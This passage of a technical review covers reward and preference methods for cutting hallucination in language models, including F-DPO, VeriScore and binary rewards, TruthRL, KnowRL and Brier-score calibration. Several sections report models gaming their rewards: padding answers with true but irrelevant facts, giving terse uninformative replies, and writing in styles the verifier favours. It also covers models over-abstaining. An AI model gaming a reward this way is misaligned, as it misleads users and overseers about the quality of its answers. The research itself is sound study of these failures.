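FactTune (Tian et al., 2023) ranked a model's answers by factuality and trained the model to prefer the more factual ones. FLAME (2024) used several training stages, with separate rewards for factuality and for following instructions. FactAlign (2024) added factuality scores for single sentences.

One finding from this period was that a model should learn from its own answers rather than from reference texts full of facts it doesn't know. Xilun Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which training on unfamiliar facts increased hallucination. A plausible reason is that training a model to write a date it couldn't have known also teaches it to make up other dates. Training on the model's own answers can instead make it more likely to state what it already knows.

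They tested this offline approach on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They sampled ten answers to each prompt, scored them with VeriScore and fine-tuned the model on the most precise ones. Average precision on six sets of questions rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the average number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. They then trained the fine-tuned model with DPO on pairs of answers with similar lengths but very different precision. Precision rose to 67.8%, and the number of supported claims rose to 25.7.

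However, GPT-4o preferred the DPO model's answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time. This *win rate* would be 50% if the two models were equally good. Matching the lengths within each pair had prevented the model from learning to be brief, but nothing in the pairs trained it to stay useful.

The approach does not always bring such large gains. When Tong Chen and colleagues ran DPO on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B model, the share of incorrect claims in long answers fell only from 61.9% to 53.4%. Fine-tuning on the most factual answers lowered it by just one percentage point.

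Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, start with the existing Skywork collection of about 80,000 pairs of answers, each with a human or model judgement of which is better. The preferred answer can be false. For example, an annotator comparing answers to a question about the capital of Australia may prefer a confident sentence about Sydney to a plain "Canberra", and DPO would then reinforce the error.

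Their method, F-DPO, labels each answer as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the other is factual, the two swap places. The method also changes the DPO loss. Write m for the difference between the two logarithms in that loss, which is the gap that DPO tries to widen between the better and the worse answer. F-DPO subtracts a penalty from it:

$$\text{loss} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\,(m-\lambda\,\Delta h)\right).$$

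Here Δh is 1 if only the worse answer is hallucinated and 0 otherwise. Pairs that don't differ in factuality therefore train the model as in ordinary DPO. For the others, the model must widen the gap by an extra λ before the loss falls to the same level. Chaduvula and colleagues set λ to 100, a large value. With β = 0.1, for example, a pair's weight in the ordinary DPO update has fallen below 1% of its maximum once m reaches 50, so the model learns almost nothing more from it. With the penalty, the weight at that point is still above 99%.

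They trained seven models on 45,000 pairs, including some in which a language model had inserted plausible errors into a true answer. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' answers from 0 to 10, and the hallucination rate is the share that scored below 5. Ordinary DPO raised this rate in five of the seven models. F-DPO lowered it in six, for example from 42.4% to 8.4% in Qwen3-8B and from 7.2% to 0.8% in Qwen2.5-14B. The rate rose from 9.8% to 11.6% in Gemma-2-2B, one of the smallest models. Swapping the labels and adding the penalty both helped. On Qwen2.5-14B, the rate after training was 8.0% with neither, 3.6% with swapping alone, 3.2% with the penalty alone and 0.8% with both.

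GPT-4o-mini had also labelled the training data, so a model could score well by learning what this judge overlooks. Its ratings agreed fairly well with human ratings on a sample, with a correlation of 0.8. TruthfulQA, the set of questions built around common misconceptions, provides better evidence because its multiple-choice version needs no judge. Qwen2.5-14B picked the one correct option 50.0% of the time before training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. These results suggest that the improvement is real but smaller than the ratings imply, although choosing a true statement is easier than writing a long answer that is true throughout.

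### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

A fixed set of pairs can't correct mistakes that the model starts making during training. Xilun Chen and colleagues therefore wanted to use GRPO and score new answers as the model produced them, so they needed a reward that the model couldn't raise by writing worse answers. Rewarding precision alone seemed unsafe, because an answer with one correct fact and no errors scores as high as an answer with fifty. If detail also earns a bonus, a model could score well by answering every question with the same accurate Wikipedia article.

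Something similar happened in their early experiments. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed but contained almost nothing about Wildes.

Their reward has a term for each concern. If F is the number of supported claims in an answer y and T the total number of claims, then

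$$R(y\mid x) = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}\!\left[y \succ y_{\text{ref}}\right],$$

and an answer in the wrong format receives −1. The first term is precision, with a 1 in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second grows with the number of supported claims, but ever more slowly. For the third, the original Llama model writes its own answer y_ref to the question, compares the two and decides which is better overall. The new answer earns μ if it wins and nothing if it loses.

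The table applies this formula to four imaginary answers about Wildes, with λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.1, two values that the researchers tried.

| Answer | Supported / all claims | Precision term | Detail term | Relevance term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safe sentence | 1 / 1 | 0.500 | 0.007 | 0 | 0.507 |
| Biography with five errors | 15 / 20 | 0.714 | 0.028 | 0.1 | 0.842 |
| The same biography without the errors | 15 / 15 | 0.938 | 0.028 | 0.1 | 1.065 |
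| Essay on immigration law | 40 / 40 | 0.976 | 0.037 | 0 | 1.013 |

The accurate biography scores higher than the essay only because of the relevance term, and the essay still scores higher than the biography with errors. The relevance verdict is worth only as much as ten percentage points of precision, which is enough to change the ranking when scores are otherwise close but not to make up for serious inaccuracy.

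The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero. It also halves the precision term of a perfect one-claim answer but lowers that of a perfect 50-claim answer by only 2%, so even this first term discourages very short answers.

The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to reason at length before answering. They then used GRPO to train it with this reward on about 4,000 prompts, which another model had written to resemble real users' factual questions. The model couldn't search the web, so any additional facts had to come from its memory. Only the final answer counted towards F and T, so its reasoning could include doubtful claims without reducing the reward.

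The main result uses λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, so it has no detail term. Average precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1%. Supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0, while unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8. GPT-4o picked the new answers 54.4% of the time.

The gains varied by question type. On especially hard prompts, precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8% and the number of supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2. The win rate on those prompts, however, was only 47.1%. On biographies, precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, so more than half of the claims were still unsupported.

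### What each term changed

Xilun Chen and colleagues also trained the model with different combinations of the three terms. All the figures are averages over the six sets of questions.

| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
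| Precision + detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision + relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone raised it by almost 25 points. The answers did not lose detail, probably because of the 1 in the denominator. But the win rate fell to 43.5%, which Chen and colleagues attribute to facts less relevant to the question.

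Adding the detail term made this worse. Precision rose again, to 74.5%, and supported claims to 38.3, but the win rate dropped to 36.9%. The researchers read the answers and found more general statements that were true but not very relevant. Such statements are easier to get right, which explains how precision and detail could improve together. An evaluation that counted only claims would have ranked this model first in the table, although it had the lowest win rate.

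Replacing the detail term with relevance brought the win rate back up to 54.4%, but precision fell to 68.1%, 1.6 points below rewarding precision alone. Rewarding precision, relevance and detail together gave 13% more supported claims than rewarding only precision and relevance, with slightly lower precision and a win rate still just above 50%. Increasing the weight on detail tenfold brought the number of supported claims to 44.2, but also added unsupported claims and pushed the win rate back below 50%.

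The detail term had a surprisingly large effect given that λ was only 0.01. At that weight, doubling the supported claims from 10 to 20 adds 0.0065 to the reward, less than a gain of one percentage point in precision would add. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so even a small difference can matter when the other terms are nearly equal. The researchers give one result per setting and don't report how much repeated runs vary, so some of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

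The table also helps to separate the benefit of training online from the benefit of a better reward. The DPO pairs were chosen for precision alone, so DPO should be compared with GRPO trained on precision alone. Online training, which scores fresh answers, was ahead by about two points in precision (69.7% against 67.8%) and about six in win rate (43.5% against 37.8%). Adding the relevance term to the reward raised the win rate by another eleven points. Most of GRPO's advantage in win rate therefore came from the better reward.

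GPT-4o's preferences are an imperfect measure of relevance, and the researchers had no people check the answers because that would have cost an estimated $4 per answer. However, they used different models for training and testing. Training with a relevance judge as small as Llama-3.1-8B still improved the much stronger GPT-4o's assessment of the answers.

### A reward of zero for any contradiction

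Tong Chen and colleagues instead simplified the reward. Their verifier compares the whole answer with eight retrieved passages, and a single contradiction lowers the reward from 1 to 0. The biography of Curie would earn 0 because it wrongly lists a prize in Medicine. Changing "Medicine" to "Chemistry" would raise the reward to 1, even though the claim about Chopin would still have no support and precision would be only 83%.

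The verifier is prompted not to treat omissions as errors and to accept background information unless the passages contradict it. Because it doesn't split answers into claims, it handles two to four times as many answers as VeriScore in the same time. Tong Chen and colleagues also argue that an all-or-nothing reward is harder to exploit. If a claim-counting score gives partial credit, a model can raise it by adding safe statements around its errors, but under the binary reward these additions can't make up for a contradiction.

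They trained Qwen3-8B with this reward and with several alternatives. In the table, the long-form rate is the share of incorrect claims, averaged over biographies and descriptions of other people, places and things. The short-form rate is the share of all questions that the model answered wrongly when it was allowed to say "I don't know". AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge the quality of replies to general requests. The last column averages ten tests of general ability, including AlpacaEval.

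| Training | Long-form hallucination rate | Short-form hallucination rate | AlpacaEval | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Reward for overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The binary reward gave the lowest hallucination rates and barely changed the AlpacaEval score. On biographies, the rate fell from 76.2% to 45.8%. The VeriScore reward reduced long-form errors nearly as much, but lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points. The reward for overall quality made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error in a reply raised the quality judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale, so accuracy had little effect on the reward.

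The comparison with VeriScore is less decisive than it looks. Tong Chen and colleagues describe that reward as the share of correct claims and do not mention the relevance term that Xilun Chen and colleagues had found necessary. Quality had also fallen in the earlier experiments when that term was left out. The binary reward therefore did better than a version of VeriScore with a known defect, and the full reward might have done as well. The gap was also smaller on Qwen3-4B, where AlpacaEval rose from 41.7 to 43.0 with the binary reward and fell to 38.4 with VeriScore.

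Changing one part of the binary reward at a time gave worse results. Chen and colleagues turned VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward, giving 1 to answers with precision above 50%, but quality still suffered. When they rewarded the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict, the model produced true but less relevant statements. When they had the same verifier rate answers from 0 to 10 instead of yes or no, the model learned to write in styles that the verifier rated highly. The benefit seems to come from judging the whole answer and giving no partial credit.

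The verifier can still miss a false claim that its passages don't cover. The researchers took these passages from at most ten web pages per prompt, which they found by using an existing answer as the search query. The long-form results are reassuring on this point, because the hallucination rate fell by 24 points on a test that required evidence for each claim.

### Why the model does not simply refuse

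"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it always earns the full reward. The KL penalty discourages the model from learning to refuse every question. Correct answers and abstentions earn the same reward, so with the penalty, the best policy keeps them in the same ratio as the starting model did.

A model might answer a question correctly 40% of the time, answer it wrongly 50% of the time, and abstain the remaining 10%.

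| | Correct | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 58.5% | 26.9% | 14.6% |
| Best policy, β = 0.5 | 70.5% | 11.9% | 17.6% |
| Best policy, β = 0.2 | 79.5% | 0.7% | 19.9% |

As β shrinks, the policy approaches 80% correct answers and 20% abstentions, the original four-to-one ratio. This assumes that the verifier catches every wrong answer and that the model already abstains some of the time.

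The calculation applies to each question separately, so the totals for a whole test can look very different. On a question where the starting model is never right, all the probability of the wrong answers goes to abstaining. PopQA, a test with many questions about obscure people and things, is an example. Before training, Qwen3-8B got about 20% of the questions right and 71% wrong, and abstained on about 8%. Afterwards it got 18% right and 27% wrong, and abstained on 55%. Nearly all of the lost errors became abstentions, presumably because the model had no correct answer to give. If every question had been like the one in the table, most of those errors would have become correct answers.

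Training doesn't seem to have removed much of the model's knowledge. When Tong Chen and colleagues required it to answer every question, its accuracy on PopQA was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training.

In long answers, models mostly abstain by leaving claims out. The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost everything the model dropped was wrong. Wang and colleagues got a much worse result with their all-or-nothing reward for answers about supplied texts, where one model lost more than half of its supported claims. Training without a KL penalty may be part of the reason, but their reward also required support for every claim instead of an absence of contradictions.

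Even with the penalty, the reward favours short answers. Suppose a model writes long biographies 90% of the time and short ones 10% of the time, and that 10% of the long ones and 50% of the short ones contain no contradiction. Accepted long biographies then make up 9% of all answers, and accepted short ones 5%. As β shrinks, the share of short biographies approaches 5/14, or 36%, more than three times the original 10%.

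In practice the effect can be stronger. When Tong Chen and colleagues set β to 0.001, one model exploited the reward by giving brief, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The formula alone doesn't predict such a collapse, since it preserves the ratios between accepted answers however small β is. But training moves the model in small steps based on a few samples, and once every accepted answer earns the same reward, only the penalty can bring back detail the model has stopped writing. The researchers did use 0.001 for the main run with Qwen3-8B without losing quality. A suitable β therefore has to be found for each model, and a value that is too small can't be detected from the reward.

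### The two rewards side by side

The two groups used different models, prompts and tests, so their results don't show which reward is better. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested both rewards under the same conditions in *Only Say What You Know*, as baselines for their own method. They describe the VeriScore reward as including the detail and relevance terms, so their comparison is fairer to that reward than Tong Chen and colleagues' comparison.

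They measured the results with a version of VeriScore that combines precision P with a measure of detail that they call recall, R. If S is the number of supported claims in an answer and |A| the number of all its claims, then

$$P = \frac{S}{|A|}, \qquad R = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

K is the number of supported claims expected from a good answer, and Luo and colleagues set it to the median across all the models' answers in the same domain. If K were 8, the biography of Curie would have a precision of 0.67, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.57. Xilun Chen and colleagues reject this kind of recall because K is "semi-arbitrary", and report the number of supported claims instead. Recall based on K does at least treat both rewards alike, though it gives no credit for supported claims beyond K.

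| Model | Precision: before | VeriScore reward | Binary reward | Recall: before | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1% | 55.5% | 54.9% | 75.0% | 73.4% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2% | 60.3% | 62.7% | 79.4% | 78.0% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.8% | 79.9% | 81.1% | 80.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4% | 54.4% | 54.6% | 63.2% | 73.5% | 74.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9% | 63.0% | 62.6% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 81.0% |

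The two rewards perform similarly. Their F1 scores differ by at most 0.7 points, and each is ahead on some models. On Qwen3-8B, the binary reward gave higher precision and lower recall, as expected from a reward that doesn't measure detail, but this pattern doesn't hold for the other models.

Neither reward improved precision by more than about 2.5 points on any model, whereas the original papers had reported gains of more than 20. On Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Xilun Chen and colleagues had used, F1 rose from 61.5 to about 68 with either reward, but all of the improvement came from recall. The trained models produced more supported facts and, in about the same proportion, more unsupported ones. The Llama models, unlike the Qwen ones, also needed a preliminary round of training to make them reason before answering, which may explain some of the increase. Luo and colleagues had no particular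 incentive to tune their competitors' methods well, so the size of the shortfall from the original results is uncertain. The comparison between the two rewards is more trustworthy, since any poor tuning should have affected both.

Luo and colleagues' own method doesn't use a reward. They observe that doubtful claims from a model's reasoning often end up in its answer. They let the model reason and answer as usual, then use VeriScore to find the share of supported claims in each reasoning step. A step counts as reliable if this share exceeds a threshold. GPT-5 rewrites the answer so that it relies only on the reliable steps and adds nothing new. They then use ordinary fine-tuning to train the model to produce the labelled reasoning followed by the rewritten answer. After training, the model has to label its own steps without looking anything up.

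The threshold follows from a simple calculation. Let a true claim be worth u₁ to the reader and a false one cost u₂. Including a claim that is true with probability p is then worth

$$u_1\,p - u_2\,(1-p),$$

which is positive only if p is greater than u₂/(u₁+u₂). If a false claim does twice as much harm as a true one does good, the model should include only claims that are at least two-thirds likely to be true. In tests with thresholds from 0.2 to 0.6, the best F1 scores came at 0.4 to 0.5. Lower thresholds let too many errors through, and higher ones removed too much that was true.

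This raised precision on Qwen3-8B from 60.2% to 70.8% but lowered recall from 79.4% to 73.1%. On Llama-3.1-8B both improved, precision to 70.4% and recall to 79.0%. VeriScore both labelled the training data and measured these gains, but training with the VeriScore reward had the same overlap. The difference in results probably comes from how specific the feedback is. A reward gives one number for the whole answer, so it takes many samples for training to isolate which claims lowered it, whereas labels on single steps mark directly where the model's knowledge was unreliable.

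Like the rewards that count claims, F1 doesn't measure whether a fact answers the question. The essay on immigration law would score well on both precision and recall. Some of the extra supported facts from the two Llama models may therefore also be irrelevant to the question, and the F1 scores can't show how many.

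## Can a reward teach a model to say that it does not know?

When a model is asked about a fact it never learned, or learned too weakly to recall, it can avoid a false answer only by abstaining. Tong Chen and colleagues' binary reward gave "I don't know" the same score as a correct answer, so only the KL penalty stopped the model from abstaining on everything. Other methods give right answers, wrong answers and abstentions three different rewards. The sizes of these rewards determine how likely an answer must be to be right before it is worth giving.

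### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues' theorem links a model's errors in generating statements to its errors in classifying them. If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, the model can do no better than give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. A date counts as valid only if its probability is above 1/364, so the model, used as a classifier, rejects every date, including the correct one. It therefore misclassifies the valid half of the test mixture, and the theorem implies that it generates a wrong date at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, of the time. If it picks a date at random, its actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

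Facts that follow no pattern are only one source of error. Some models are poor at a particular task. For example, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out letter by letter and counts them correctly. Models also repeat misconceptions from their training text. Better models and cleaner text can reduce these errors, but neither can supply a fact that nobody wrote down, such as a person's birthday.

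Kalai and colleagues regard hallucination as avoidable. A program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never make a false claim. They argue that language models keep guessing after later training because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other reply, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". A model that guessed 1,000 unknown birthdays would get about three right and 997 wrong, but it would still outscore a model that said "I don't know" every time.

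"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate replies from 1 to 10, and its instructions may lead it to rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

### From rewards to thresholds

Suppose a right answer earns r₊, a wrong one r₋ and an abstention r₀. An answer with probability p of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining if

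$$p\,r_+ + (1-p)\,r_- > r_0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{r_0-r_-}{r_+-r_-}.$$

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing the threshold first. Each test question would include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses t/(1−t) points. Putting these values into the formula gives a threshold of t.

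The training method *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives +2, +1 and −1 respectively. Under KnowRL's scheme, a model with probability p of being right gets an average reward of 3p − 1 for answering and 1 for abstaining, so abstaining gives the higher reward whenever p is below two-thirds (*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, 2026).

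| Scheme | Right | Abstains | Wrong | Answer if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1/2 |
| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2/3 |
| Confidence target of 75% | 1 | 0 | −3 | 3/4 |
| Confidence target of 90% | 1 | 0 | −9 | 9/10 |

KnowRL's rewards look generous, but subtracting 1 from each gives +1, 0 and −2 without changing which choice is best. It is therefore stricter than TruthRL. (Kalai and colleagues' paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% target, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to KnowRL's two-thirds.)

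Unlike most earlier penalties, the proposal tells the model the threshold. A single model can then do best at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers, whereas with a hidden threshold a cautious model does best under one penalty and a bold model under another. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument published in *Nature*, calls tests that state their penalties "open-rubric" evaluations. TruthRL and KnowRL instead train a model for one fixed threshold.

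### When the model misjudges its chances

A threshold works only as well as the model's estimate of p. An error in that estimate does no harm if the estimate and the true probability are on the same side of the threshold, because the model still makes the right choice. If they fall on opposite sides, the expected loss is

$$(r_+-r_-)\,\left|\,p-\text{threshold}\,\right|.$$

The table gives the loss as a percentage of the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers, so the two schemes are comparable.

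| True chance of being right | Model's estimate | TruthRL | KnowRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 75% | Answers, loses 5% | Answers, loses 22% |
| 60% | 75% | Answers, loses nothing | Answers, loses 7% |
| 70% | 60% | Answers, loses nothing | Abstains, loses 3% |
| 70% | 45% | Abstains, loses 20% | Abstains, loses 3% |

KnowRL's higher threshold discourages overconfidence more strongly than TruthRL's lower one, which does more to discourage excessive doubt. Overconfidence seems more common. Before training, the Llama model that Wei and colleagues used was highly confident in most of its answers, and a large share of them were wrong.

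The model never has to state an estimate during training. GRPO reinforces an abstention if its reward is above the average for the group of sampled replies. With TruthRL's rewards, this happens whenever the group contains more wrong answers than right ones. For example, the rewards for one right answer, three wrong ones and an abstention average −0.4, so GRPO reinforces the abstention, whose reward is 0.

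This signal is noisy when groups are small. A model that answers a question correctly 60% of the time should answer it. But in a group with four attempts and one abstention, wrong answers outnumber right ones about 18% of the time, and the update then pushes the model towards abstaining. A new question comes with no group of answers to compare, so the model must have learned to recognise from the question or its own reasoning when it is likely to be wrong.

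### What TruthRL and KnowRL changed

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with a language model as the verifier. They tested the models on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents. For comparison, they trained with a right-or-wrong reward that gave −1 to both abstentions and wrong answers. The figures below are Llama's averages over the four tests, as shares of all questions.

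| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With documents** | | | |
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| **Without documents** | | | |
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The right-or-wrong reward almost eliminated abstentions, as one would expect from Kalai and colleagues' argument. When the model answered without documents, this reward also raised the share of wrong answers by 10 percentage points. TruthRL cut wrong answers by more than half, both with and without documents.

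Comparing the models trained with the two rewards gives a rough check on whether TruthRL's model abstained on the right questions. With documents, the model that always answered got 7.8 points more right and 28.9 points more wrong than TruthRL's. If the two models had otherwise learned the same things, answers to the questions on which TruthRL's model abstained would have been right about 21% of the time. Without documents, the figure is 12%. Both are well below the threshold of one-half, so most of the abstentions were justified. On a set of hard CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, TruthRL's model abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%.

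Without documents, Qwen's share of wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, but its share of right answers also fell, from 22.7% to 18.6%. The benefit was smaller in a stronger model, Llama-3.3-70B, whose wrong answers fell from 28.6% to 21.0% while its right answers stayed at about 51%.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, which lets us test the threshold formula. They used Llama on CRAG with documents.

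| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1/4 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 1/2 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 3/4 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Models trained with a higher threshold abstain more often, as they should. Raising the threshold from 1/2 to 3/4 cut right answers by 6.1 percentage points and wrong answers by 3.6, so about 63% of the dropped answers had been right, which is within the 50% to 75% that the formula predicts. Raising it from 1/4 to 1/2 dropped answers of which only 13% had been right, while the formula predicts between 25% and 50%. The model trained with the lowest threshold was evidently still answering questions it should have declined.

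Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best because it gives the highest score for right answers minus wrong ones. But that score is the same as the average reward when abstaining earns 0, so a model trained with that reward would be expected to score highest. If each abstention earned half a point in the final score, the model trained with +0.5 would score 51.6 and the model trained with 0 would score 49.2.

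Scoring fresh answers mattered here too. After DPO on fixed pairs, Llama was wrong on 51.1% of questions with documents. Renewing the pairs after each round lowered the error rate to 31.7% in the third round, but it rose to 42.8% in the fourth.

KnowRL combines its three-way reward with a reward for correct formatting and, when the model answers incorrectly, a reward for the factual accuracy of its reasoning. Accurate reasoning can therefore offset some of the penalty for a wrong answer, which lowers the threshold below two-thirds. Ren and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with seven billion parameters, and tested it on SimpleQA.

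| | Right | Wrong | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before KnowRL | 1.7% | 78.0% | 20.3% |
| After KnowRL | 1.7% | 57.7% | 40.7% |

The drop in errors came entirely from refusals. The trained model still attempted 59% of the questions and got only about 3% of those right. A model that followed the reward's threshold would have refused nearly every question on this test, so the trained model had only partly learned to follow it.

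### Rewarding an honest level of confidence

A model that abstains below a fixed threshold gives the reader no way to tell a 55% answer from a 99% one. It could state its confidence instead, but this needs a reward under which honesty pays. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) designed one in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

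$$R = c-(q-c)^2.$$

The squared term is the *Brier score*, an old measure of the quality of weather forecasts. If the answer is right with probability p, its expected value is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the penalty is smallest when q equals p. A scoring rule with this property is called *proper*. Many reasonable-looking penalties are not proper, including the absolute difference |q − c|. The table compares the two penalties for an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

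| Stated confidence | Expected squared penalty | Expected plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under the plain distance, the model does best by claiming certainty. Under the squared penalty, it does best by reporting 70%.

The Brier score would not work as the whole reward, because a model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state a confidence of 0 and incur no penalty. Adding c prevents this. If the model states its confidence honestly, the expected reward becomes p − p(1−p), which is p². An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49, one with a 30% chance earns 0.09 and a deliberately wrong answer earns 0, so the model should give its most probable answer and state its confidence honestly. The logarithmic score is also a proper rule, but it could not replace the Brier score here. Its penalty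 has no upper limit, and it would penalize the 30% answer so heavily that a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn more.

Damani and colleagues reported that ordinary right-or-wrong training made models' stated confidence less accurate, while their reward made it more accurate without reducing the number of correct answers. Unlike a threshold, their reward also reflects how far the stated confidence is from the true probability. Being 10 points off lowers the reward by 0.01 on average, and being 30 points off lowers it by 0.09, whatever the true probability is. Readers can then choose how confident the model must be before they accept an answer, perhaps 90% for a drug dose and 50% for a pub quiz.

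The drawback of having a model state its confidence is that it still answers every question. Wei and colleagues point out that false answers remain in the text even when the confidence is perfectly calibrated. Stating confidence can also produce odd prose. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that is "1/365 certain" of somebody's birthday.

### Does the reward add knowledge?

Without documents, neither TruthRL nor KnowRL increased the share of right answers. The right-or-wrong reward raised Llama's share from 32.1% to 36.7%, but the model was also attempting all the questions it used to decline, and some guesses succeed. TruthRL increased the share only when the model had documents to read, so the model may have learned to use them better.

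This is what one would expect, because GRPO can reinforce a right answer only if the model produces one. Often the model gives the right answer only some of the time. Before any training, Wei and colleagues found that sampling several replies from Llama and taking the most common one increased right answers and abstentions and reduced errors. Reward training can make that reply more likely on the first attempt. But if the right answer never appears in the samples, the model can learn only to abstain.

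In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) object that abstention merely hides the problem, and they tried to add the missing facts instead. They believe that common facts crowd out rare ones. If a training text mentions brand A's red shoes a thousand times as often as brand B's blue ones, the model may learn that shoes are red and ignore the brand. When asked what Yungay is the capital of, a base model ranked the correct answer, Yungay Province, 29th, with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻³³, which is too low for any realistic number of samples to produce it.

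Their method continues pretraining with two losses. They first collect the wrong answers the model most often favours for each type of question. DPO then trains the model to prefer the correct answer over these, and the ordinary next-word loss trains it to write the correct answer. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B on PopQA. The last column is the share of questions for which the correct answer was among the model's 50 most likely candidates.

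| Training | Right | Correct answer among 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 31.6% |
| DPO alone | 9.7% | 18.1% |
| Next-word loss alone | 30.0% | 60.4% |
| Both | 37.7% | 66.4% |

DPO alone made the results worse, perhaps because it shifted probability from the collected wrong answers to other wrong ones. Most of the improvement came from the next-word loss, which is ordinary training on the correct answers, and adding DPO to it helped further. The pattern was less clear on a second set of facts, drawn from Wikidata, where DPO alone raised accuracy from 20.7% to 33.8% and the full method raised it to 46.2%.

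Neither loss rewards answers the model finds by itself, since every training pair contains the reference answer. Liu and colleagues appear to have trained on the same PopQA questions they used for testing, repeating the set three times. The result therefore shows that a model can memorise a list of facts, but not that it will be more accurate about facts missing from the list. They report no noticeable decline in general ability, although the model's score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 71.8 to 66.1.

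Teaching a model more facts and teaching it to abstain are better seen as complements. A developer can train a model on any fact that someone has written down, but Kalai and colleagues note that some real questions have no available answer, no matter how large the model is or how well it searches.

### When abstaining takes over

A model that declines to answer every question makes no errors, and training can push a model towards this behaviour. *KARL* (2026) traces the problem to groups of samples that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In these groups, training reinforces abstaining whenever its reward is higher than that of a wrong answer.

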